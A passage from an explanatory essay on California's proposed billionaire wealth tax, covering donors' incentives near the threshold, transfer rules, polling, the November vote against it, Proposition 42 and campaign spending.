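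The proposal seems to have increased some people's giving in the short run. Fox Business' *Some rich Californians are giving away cash* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some were donating to get below $1 billion because they trusted charities more than the state. The incentive was strong near the threshold. Someone with $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million, but nothing after giving away $100 million, so the gift would have cost them only $45 million. Someone with $100 billion would have saved five cents for each dollar given.

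Under the tax proposal in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, people would still have counted as the owners of property worth more than $1 million if they transferred it for less than its market value after 15 October 2025, even to a charity. A pledge to give would have reduced the tax only if the donor had made it by that date and the charity could enforce it. People who gave after that date might therefore have owed tax on property they no longer had.

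In May about 54% of California voters generally supported the proposed tax on billionaires' wealth, but in November 52% voted against it. Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bars the state from taxing people's financial assets in future, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). The tax's opponents outspent its supporters by ten to one. Their main committee raised more than $333 million, nearly a third of it from the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Eric Schmidt, one of the five men in Friedman's ageing example, also gave a large sum.

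Critics of great wealth see the campaign as strong evidence that the rich can use their money to protect it from voters. The campaign's $333 million was a third of one per cent of the $100 billion at stake, so it would have been worth spending for the people facing the tax even if it had only slightly improved their chances. But the spending alone can't explain the result. The Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, opposed the tax, and so did Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association. At the same election Californians extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000 to pay for education, and Washington State's voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million. Many people who will tax high incomes therefore seem wary of taxing wealth.

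The tax would have met the democratic objections to private giving more fully than the other arrangements, because voters would have approved it and elected officials would have spent the money. But it would have been slow, since the first payments were due in 2027 and billionaires could have spread them over five years. Supporters say they may try again in 2028, but they would first have to persuade voters to undo Proposition 42.
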